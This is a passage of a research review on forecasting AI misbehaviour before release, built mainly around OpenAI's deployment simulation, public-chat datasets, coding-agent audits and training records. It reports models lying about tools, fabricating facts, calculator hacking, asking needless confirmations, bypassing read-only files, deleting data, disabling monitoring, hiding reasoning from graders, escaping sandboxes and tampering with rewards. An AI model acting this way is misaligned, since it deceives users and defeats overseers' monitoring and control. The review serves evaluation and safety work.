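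Other medical research suggests that results depend on how closely a test resembles a conversation. Harvard Medical School describes a study in which four language models did well on exam-style questions but worse in simulated conversations with patients. Gringras found that removing the answer options similarly lowered scores on general knowledge tests but raised them on tests of bias and sycophancy. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a more realistic test will give a worse result.

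Better benchmarks alone may not close the gap between test results and real use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that healthcare benchmarks rely on assumptions that no benchmark can check, such as that the outcome they measure is a good stand-in for the one that matters to patients.

Few studies test medical language models on data from real patient care. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations, of which only 5% used such data. A later review of 4,609 studies found 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data. Even data from real care can leave out difficult cases, as in one dataset that included only visits about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis.

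*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) follows a language model built into a health-records system through 4.5 months of live use and tries to predict which answers clinicians will reject. Clinicians' feedback is a better criterion than another benchmark score because it is a real outcome from ordinary work. It is incomplete, though, because clinicians may accept a wrong answer without noticing the error.

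## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked against production traffic

Developers rarely publish a forecast of how often a new model will misbehave and then check it against real use. OpenAI has done this with deployment simulation, which tests an unreleased model on the openings of real conversations. Most of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two of the real rate, and the method was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become much more or less common. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming the new model would behave like the last one, and one was wrong by a factor of about 21.

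### How a deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
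4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions for the graders, which are language models that label each reply. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose a user discusses a tax form with GPT-5.2 over several messages, then asks it to check a total. The simulation deletes GPT-5.2's answer and gives the rest of the conversation to GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 falsely says it checked the total, the grader flags the reply. If the grader flags 250 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 250 per 100,000.

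The simulation covers only one reply, so it cannot show how a user would respond to the new model or how the conversation would continue. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### The data and the timing

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

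The dishonesty categories refine those in an earlier study that three of the researchers published in December 2025. OpenAI based its first public forecasts on that study. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes these forecasts as a pilot and notes that the earlier research could predict whether rates would rise very sharply. The card estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000.

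The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in early March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts could not have been fitted to the results, but they were not true pre-release forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

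### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that the new model would misbehave at the previous model's real rates. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relied on these adversarial prompts when deciding whether to release a model, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories, all of which involve disallowed content.

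To predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, the researchers simulated both the old model and the new one and compared the rates. Across three releases, the nine categories gave 27 changes to predict, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the adversarial prompts. Its one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which became less common in the simulation but more common in real use. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

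The gap between the two methods is partly due to ties. Three of the adversarial prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt. The prompts gave no direction of change in these cases, which Williams and colleagues counted as errors. On the ten other large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the adversarial prompts seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine.

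The ties show a weakness of a fixed set of prompts. Extremist content became more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although it remained rare. The adversarial prompts failed to predict this increase, which the simulation predicted but underestimated.

### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and real rates, based on 20 categories in each of three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

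Neither figure shows that the simulation beat a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for no change, and the median error is about 1.5 for both. The two methods did well on different categories, as this selection shows:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of simulation | Error of no change |
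|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |

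The rates are per 100,000 replies.

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. This behaviour became more than three times as common in GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

The researchers had registered two hypotheses, that the simulation would be more accurate than the no-change forecast and that it would be more accurate than the adversarial prompts. To get rates from the adversarial prompts, they fitted a line for each category relating three earlier models' failures on the prompts to their real rates. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this was a fairly weak baseline. They scored all the forecasts by negative log-likelihood.

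| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Better than no change | *p* | Better than adversarial prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues made two errors that favoured the simulation. One weakened the adversarial-prompt forecasts, and the other put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the final result against adversarial prompts as confirmation of their hypothesis, even though *p* (the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage) is below 0.05. The March forecasts, the only ones they made before release,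 did not significantly beat either alternative.

A few common misbehaviours largely determine how the simulation compares with a forecast of no change, because negative log-likelihood gives them more weight. Fabricated facts hurt the simulation's average most, and without that category the average would have slightly favoured the simulation. There is some reason to distrust the category, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details from conversations may lead the grader to flag honest replies as fabrications. But it would be wrong to drop a category because of its result, and the simulation's success in forecasting lies about tools helped its average almost as much as fabricated facts hurt it.

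Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split exaggerates the contrast, because a no-change forecast must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. Nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into. Still, large changes matter most for a release decision, and a no-change forecast can never predict one. A developer that already knows its last model's rates can use the simulation as a warning of large changes, though it may not give a better estimate for every category.

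### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 ran fake web searches to do arithmetic, a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. They found it in a retrospective audit of a simulation of GPT-5.1's release.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that such audits can find unknown problems, because it comes from a single case in which the behaviour was relatively common and the researchers already knew about it.

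The method did much worse at predicting how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast a fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but the rate roughly tripled to 35.2. A developer that relied on this forecast might have stopped working on the problem.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

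### Environment error and conversation shift

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release by running a further simulation, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in its own real conversations. This gives three rates for each misbehaviour:

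- *f*, the forecast, from GPT-5.4's simulated replies in GPT-5.2's conversations
- *s*, from GPT-5.4's simulated replies in its own conversations
- *r*, the real rate

The ratio of forecast to real rate is then

*f*/*r* = (*f*/*s*) × (*s*/*r*).

The first factor, *f*/*s*, reflects only the change in conversations, because *f* and *s* share the same model and simulated environment. The second, *s*/*r*, reflects only the change in environment, because *s* and *r* share the same model and source of conversations. The two effects can partly cancel. If the simulated environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by 50%, the forecast is 75% of the real rate.

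The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. This is good news for the method because the software, unlike what users ask, is under the developer's control.

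Before releasing a new model, a developer can also estimate the environment error by having the current model regenerate replies in its own conversations and comparing the results with its real rates of misbehaviour. This would show which forecasts to distrust, if the error affects the new model in roughly the same way.

The production misbehaviour rates used to check the forecasts are unstable. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to system prompts during the period. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

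### Whether the model can tell simulation from use

The simulation uses real conversations, so a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this by applying their three measures of evaluation awareness to GPT-5.2's replies in real use, simulated use and traditional tests.

| Measure of evaluation awareness | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
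| Wrote that it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about how others would grade or monitor it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. The traditional tests were often easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that looked like tests came mostly from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

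This is good evidence that simulation avoids the most obvious clues. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started. An unreleased model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might notice the difference. The experiment also did not test whether the lower awareness made the forecasts more accurate.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

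Deployment simulation is harder for agents because the files and services they use may have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to the live versions would be risky. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to generate the responses the tools would probably have given.

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the model that simulated the tools four kinds of help:

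- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no help and 49.5% when it had all four kinds of help. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool a judge of this kind, so a different judge might do better.

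Realistic-looking sessions are useful only if they also produce realistic rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 regenerated its own sessions, it misbehaved at close to the real rates, with differences that OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". This is evidence that the simulated environment produces realistic rates, but it does not test whether the method can forecast a new model's behaviour.

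### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish simulation results with new models, but it has not always been able to check their accuracy. In April 2026, it called the method "still experimental" and warned that its estimates for GPT-5.5 were sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that by June the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison between those estimates and GPT-5.5's real rates. The company could have avoided this problem by keeping a copy of the old version to score the old forecasts.

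For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI compared simulations of the old and new models so that any shared bias would cancel out. The company forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work, and it saw no calculator hacking. It treated a change as significant if *p* was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. Among 20 unchanged categories, up to two would be expected to pass that test by chance.

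The card also reports the environment error, which OpenAI estimated by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but it could not explain several of those for misaligned behaviour.

In the simulation of coding agents, Sol took more actions than GPT-5.5 that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring systems. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. This is one of the few checks of a forecast about serious misbehaviour by agents. But some of the simulated sessions came from employees who were already using an early version of Sol, so the comparison is closer to a test of concurrent validity than of predictive validity.

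OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported the opposite trend. On 54,218 simulated tasks, graders found serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, but there are two other reasons for caution.

One complication is that Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI gives less weight to the comparison with the original sessions because several models produced them, and notes that a judge mistook the simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time. It also found a similar reduction in serious misbehaviour, about 57%, among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. But this check cannot exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without saying so in its reasoning.

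The graders also rely on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the graders missed.

### Which kind of access the forecasts depend on

Deployment simulation requires privileged access in the form of production data, a way to run the unreleased model under realistic conditions and, for dishonest behaviour, the model's chain of thought. The auditor does not need to inspect weights or activations, so the results are evidence for the value of production data but provide little evidence about white-box access.

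These results also do not show how much production data adds to a black-box audit, because both of the simpler forecasts used it too. The no-change forecast requires the previous model's real misbehaviour rates. The adversarial prompts come from real conversations, and the researchers used real rates to convert the results from those prompts into forecasts. Williams and colleagues came closer to an outsider's position when they repeated the method with public conversations and hid the model's reasoning from the graders.

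Researchers could use the same set-up to measure the incremental validity of white-box access. They could run probes on the activations behind each simulated reply, make one forecast with the probe readings and one without, and score both after release.

### What the simulation can miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Developers could sample more heavily from conversations that seem likely to cause failures and then correct the estimate for this, as Wu and Hilton did with small models. This works only if the old conversations include situations that trigger the failure.

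Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that none occurred at a rate above about 0.003%. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average. The calculation assumes that the audit always notices a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

An experiment with OpenAI's monitor for coding agents gives reason to doubt this assumption. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or higher. When OpenAI removed the description of a category from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated, the monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases 2 or higher. But it rated fewer than half of them 3 or higher, so reviewers might not have seen the rest.

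Old conversations may not include the requests users will make of a more capable model, or the tools it will have. The models in the study belonged to one series and followed each other within months. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some unknown failures will inevitably appear only in real use, and describes a way to find them from users' reactions.

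Imperfect graders can make a forecast look better or worse than it is. Because the same grader labels replies before and after release, it can make the same mistakes both times, and the forecast will then match the measured outcome even though both are wrong. False flags can also make an increase look smaller. If a grader wrongly flags 20 replies per 100,000 and real misbehaviour doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the measured rate rises from 30 to 40, an increase of only a third. On 21 real coding sessions that OpenAI had labelled as serious misbehaviour, its monitor gave the right rating 97.6% of the time, but it rated only 69% of 63 borderline cases as serious.

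The ChatGPT forecasts also leave out much of what OpenAI's models do. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the API, Codex sessions, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. Misbehaviour could be more or less common in any of these. The separate coding simulations cover only OpenAI employees, who may give agents different tasks and permissions from other users.

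OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the graders, built the simulation and scored the results. The study is more credible because the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, published a result that went against their method and corrected errors that had favoured it. But no outsider can repeat the main analysis without OpenAI's private conversations. An outside assessor with access to them could hold the frozen forecasts and graders, then run the comparison after release.

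## How well outsiders can predict without private data or reasoning

Deployment simulation normally depends on recent private conversations and the model's raw chain of thought, both of which only the developer has. Researchers at OpenAI removed each and scored the resulting forecasts against real production rates. This is a rare direct test of incremental validity, because the models and the criterion stay the same while the access changes.

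Private conversations clearly improved the forecasts. The chain of thought made less difference on average, although it helped a lot in predicting one kind of dishonesty. The researchers did not test access to weights, activations or training records, so their results don't show whether any of these would improve a forecast.

### Replacing private conversations with public ones

WildChat is a public collection of one million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if they agreed to have their conversations published. According to *WildChat*, it covers more languages and a wider range of potentially toxic uses than other popular datasets of this kind.

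Williams and colleagues picked 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They then graded the replies as before.

The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a misbehaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 16 or 98, and one off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 23 or 70. A gap this large between the two averages would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.00014). The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

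Predicting that a new model will misbehave as often as the previous one may be more accurate than running a simulation with WildChat. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a geometric mean error of about 1.8 for this no-change forecast and 1.75 for the simulation with private data. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the errors, so one huge error cannot dominate it. Outsiders can't make the no-change forecast because they don't know how often the previous model misbehaved in real use. A developer could therefore help them considerably by publishing those rates, without releasing any conversations.

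*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models by adding o3 and GPT-5. Across 19 categories, WildChat forecasts correlated with real rates at 0.65, well below the 0.91 that OpenAI reported for private data with a slightly different set of models and categories.

They also ranked the five models on each misbehaviour, once by the WildChat forecasts and once by the real rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although those conversations took place long before the model existed. Old public conversations can therefore reveal faults specific to a new model.

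An actual outsider would probably do worse. Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat replies with the real product's full set of safeguards, which outsiders usually can't reproduce. They also used OpenAI's graders and definitions of misbehaviour. An outsider forecasting before release would also need access to the unreleased model. Williams and colleagues preregistered no hypotheses about WildChat, so these results are less protected against selective analysis than the main forecasts for GPT-5.4.

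### Hiding the model's reasoning

The researchers graded the WildChat replies for dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour a second time, with the model's chain of thought hidden. The graders could still see the model's final answers and tool use.

| Analysis of misaligned behaviour | Models | Mean error with reasoning | Mean error without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
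| Sheahan and Carroll | 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences between the two sets of figures to the additional models. If nothing else changed, the forecasts for o3 and GPT-5 must have been off by a factor of five or six on average. These are the oldest of the five models, so the age of the WildChat conversations probably doesn't explain these errors. The two analyses also used slightly different lists of categories, which may explain part of the difference.

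In both analyses, access to reasoning reduced the average error by a tenth to a fifth. Williams and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.115), but they had only three models and a handful of categories, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

The comparison was biased in favour of reasoning, because the graders that measured the real rates could also read the reasoning and may have repeated the same mistakes. This bias makes the small benefit of reasoning more striking.

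A forecast of a rate can be accurate even when the grader mislabels some replies. Suppose WildChat conversations cause a misbehaviour 50% more often than real ones do, and a grader without access to reasoning misses a third of the cases. The two errors cancel, and the forecast is exactly right. An auditor who wanted to find and fix individual failures would still miss a third of them.

Hiding the reasoning worsened forecasts of concealed uncertainty the most, roughly tripling their error. Williams and colleagues define this category as presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. Suppose a user asks when a museum opens, and the model writes in its reasoning that it is guessing but answers "9 a.m." without qualification. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell that the model was unsure, even by checking whether the answer is correct, because a guess can be right.

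Sheahan and Carroll do not single out fabricated facts as badly affected by the missing reasoning, although OpenAI defines them as claims that the model presents as true despite indicating otherwise in its reasoning. A grader can often recognise a false claim from its own knowledge, which may partly make up for not seeing the reasoning. It may be able to detect lies about tools from the record of what the tools returned alone.

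### Where public conversations fail

Predictions based on WildChat had errors about 37 times larger in six categories than in the others. Sheahan and Carroll consider these six the most relevant to agents, and they include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have completed work. The difference between the two groups was also significant on a measure based on negative log-likelihood, which allows for chance variation in rare events.

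The figure of 37 probably reflects a few extreme misses. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of all WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so errors in the six categories can't typically have been 37 times larger than elsewhere. A few extreme misses would also explain why the average error for misaligned behaviour was only 3.6, if that average is a geometric mean.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of agentic work. The six categories include concealed uncertainty and fabricated facts, which are common in ordinary chat. The six are also among the study's eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, while most of the other categories are disallowed content, so the larger errors could partly reflect a difference between dishonesty and disallowed content. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic tasks are much less common than in Codex, so the study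 gives no direct evidence about coding agents.

Still, WildChat is likely to be a poor guide to agents. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The people who agreed to share their conversations may also have avoided sensitive subjects. *ShareChat* (2025) calls this observer bias, because users in such datasets usually know that others may read what they write.

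Newer collections solve some of these problems and create others. *sharetrawl* (2026) contains 244,484 conversations from nine AI services, some as recent as September 2026, that users had published themselves. But people tend to publish conversations that are impressive, funny or outrageous. An automated grader flagged 10.4% of the conversations with Grok as harmful and 4.1% of those with ChatGPT, and these figures may reflect what each service's users like to share as much as how the models behave. A developer could test how well such a collection predicts real rates by repeating OpenAI's comparison on it.

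### Public records of coding agents

Outsiders can also study a growing number of real coding sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs, and warns that these early adopters may not be typical. *AgentLogs* (2026) is much larger, with 635,886 sessions from popular GitHub projects, nearly all with the Copilot agent.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) used 100 sessions from SWE-chat to test whether agents exceed their users' instructions. They cut each session at a natural break and had another language model, the auditor, continue it by playing both the user and the computer. The auditor steered the session towards a situation where the agent might exceed its instructions, such as when a read-only file blocks its task. A judge then scored only what happened after the cut.

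The continuations looked realistic. When a judge compared them with other real sessions, it chose the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. On the same test, it chose the original sessions 43% of the time and scenarios the auditor invented from scratch 29% of the time. In 900 audits, no model stated that it was being tested, and only five raised the possibility.

These audits show what an agent does once a situation arises, whereas a forecast also has to include how often it arises:

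rate in use = share of sessions with the situation × share of those in which the agent misbehaves.

The three models that Lim and Neo tested bypassed the read-only protection in 87–94% of audits. If a protected file blocks an agent in one real session in 500, a 90% bypass rate means misbehaviour in 0.18% of sessions; if it blocks an agent in one session in 50, the figure is 1.8%. Outsiders might be able to use a collection such as AgentLogs to estimate how often protected files block agents.

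They would also need to know what instructions users give. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against changing read-only files, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the protection, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. Moonshot had reported that Kimi K3 could be too proactive, which gives the finding some support from outside the study.

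The method can also underestimate misbehaviour. In another scenario, the agent was supposed to come across a colleague's login details, but in some audits it never ran a command that would have revealed them. Lim and Neo had no production rates to compare with their results, so the audits are a promising source of forecasts, but nobody has yet tested how accurate those forecasts are.

### Ranking models from different companies

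Developers can't examine one another's private conversations, but anyone can run several companies' models on WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat conversations. They had GPT-5.4 flag replies for any kind of misalignment instead of using OpenAI's categories, because each company has its own rules about acceptable content.

Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with one that Jan Leike of Anthropic had published in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike's ranking came from Petri audits, which put models in invented high-stakes situations and try to make them misbehave. For the 11 models in both studies, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Some models in Leike's chart were unlabeled, so Sheahan and Carroll had to identify them by release date.

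This agreement is surprising because short everyday conversations have little in common with scenarios about deception or resistance to shutdown. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is correct. WildChat may pick up a model's broad tendency towards safe behaviour, which also governs its behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case both methods measure general quality and neither reveals much about rare, serious misbehaviour.

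*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides some support for the more cautious explanation. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that a single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation in scores. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, and more capable models tended to do better overall. But self-preservation was almost unrelated to this factor. Two tests could therefore rank models in nearly the same order without either predicting which model would resist being shut down. The evidence is not fully independent, because Petrova and Burden developed some of their scenarios with Petri. The sample of 24 models is also small for an analysis of 37 behaviours.

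Progress over time could also produce much of the agreement. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became considerably more aligned during 2025. If newer models are better at almost everything, any two reasonable tests will rank models similarly.

Sheahan and Carroll worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, because the judge and those models follow similar policies. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only five of 105 pairs changed places. The order therefore does not depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The agreement with Anthropic's Petri ranking is more reassuring, because the two rankings would probably have differed more if OpenAI's judge strongly favoured its own company's models.

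Other audits agree much less. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten leading models and found that the tests agreed no more than chance would predict on which models were most biased. Even when rankings agree, they don't show how often a behavior occurs. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes that Petri's developers found its absolute scores unstable, although its comparisons between models were informative.

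The ranking across companies also hasn't been checked against real use. OpenAI has checked WildChat forecasts only for its own models, and the WildChat conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they may suit those models better than others. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to run the same check.

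## Whether training records predict later behaviour

OpenAI's comparisons did not include the records a developer keeps while it trains a model. These records can help explain why a model misbehaves, and experiments show that changing the training changes later behaviour. There is much less evidence that anyone can forecast a model's behaviour from the records of an ordinary training run. When Anthropic compared five of its models, the one that showed a fault least often late in training scored second worst when tested for that fault.

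### What the records contain

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes what an outside auditor could examine. An environment consists of a practice task, its tools and the program that grades it.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Whether an unwanted tendency appeared during training and later disappeared from view |
| Training data and environments | Which tasks the model can cheat on or cannot solve honestly |
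| Transcripts and rewards | Whether the model cheated, how it justified this and whether it earned a reward |
| The developer's decisions | Which warning signs the developer saw and how it changed the training in response |

Apollo Research is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming model can evade an audit of the finished version only if it hides its actions well and auditors can't follow its reasoning. Apollo Research thinks an earlier checkpoint would likely either hide its actions poorly or reason in a way auditors can follow, though it is very uncertain about this. It plans to assess earlier checkpoints itself.

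A developer's repeated attempts to fix a model can make its reasoning less reliable as evidence. If the developer adds new training whenever it sees alarming reasoning, the model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without becoming any safer. This could also happen by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs mistakenly trained on the chain of thought, which the company tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

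Training records can predict behaviour after release only if the behaviour that training rewards generalises to other situations. Suppose a model earns full marks on a programming task by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. It may learn to edit the tests in this kind of task, or to get a high score by any means available. The transcript would look the same in both cases, but the second lesson is much more dangerous after release.

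Models sometimes generalise in ways few people would expect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned, and training on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century.

### Experiments that change the training

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have a similar effect. A model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also became misaligned in other situations.

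In August 2026, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real environments with known flaws. Models had cheated in some of these environments during earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that others were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed system meant to contain it), tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The model misbehaved less before this training, which is good evidence that the flawed environments caused the change.

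Anthropic gave figures for one of these tests in a September 2026 analysis of its cybersecurity incidents. Models had to find a hidden piece of text, and could succeed only by breaking into a simulated company system and then attacking a simulated version of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The model trained on flawed environments carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an error bar from about 26% to 52%, while eight production models never did.

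An error bar of that width suggests about 50 runs. If Anthropic ran each production model equally often, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to about 6%. Claude Mythos 5 was one of the eight, although it had already taken harmful actions on the real internet. A score of 0% on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

The experiment also gives some reason to think that training records can add to a black-box audit. The model trained on flawed environments appeared well aligned in tests with no obvious grader to satisfy. Auditors who relied on such tests could easily have missed the problem, but knowing about the 80 environments would have given them a reason to look for it.

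But an auditor of a real training run would rarely see such a clear warning, because flawed environments make up only part of the training. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month to review them. It flagged more than 10% for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released before that review, never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A modest share of flawed environments may therefore not be enough to produce this behaviour, but these results don't show what share would be.

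Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms, which kept it in training for longer. An auditor who counted only the confirmed flaws would have underestimated the problem.

### Two versions of Mythos 5

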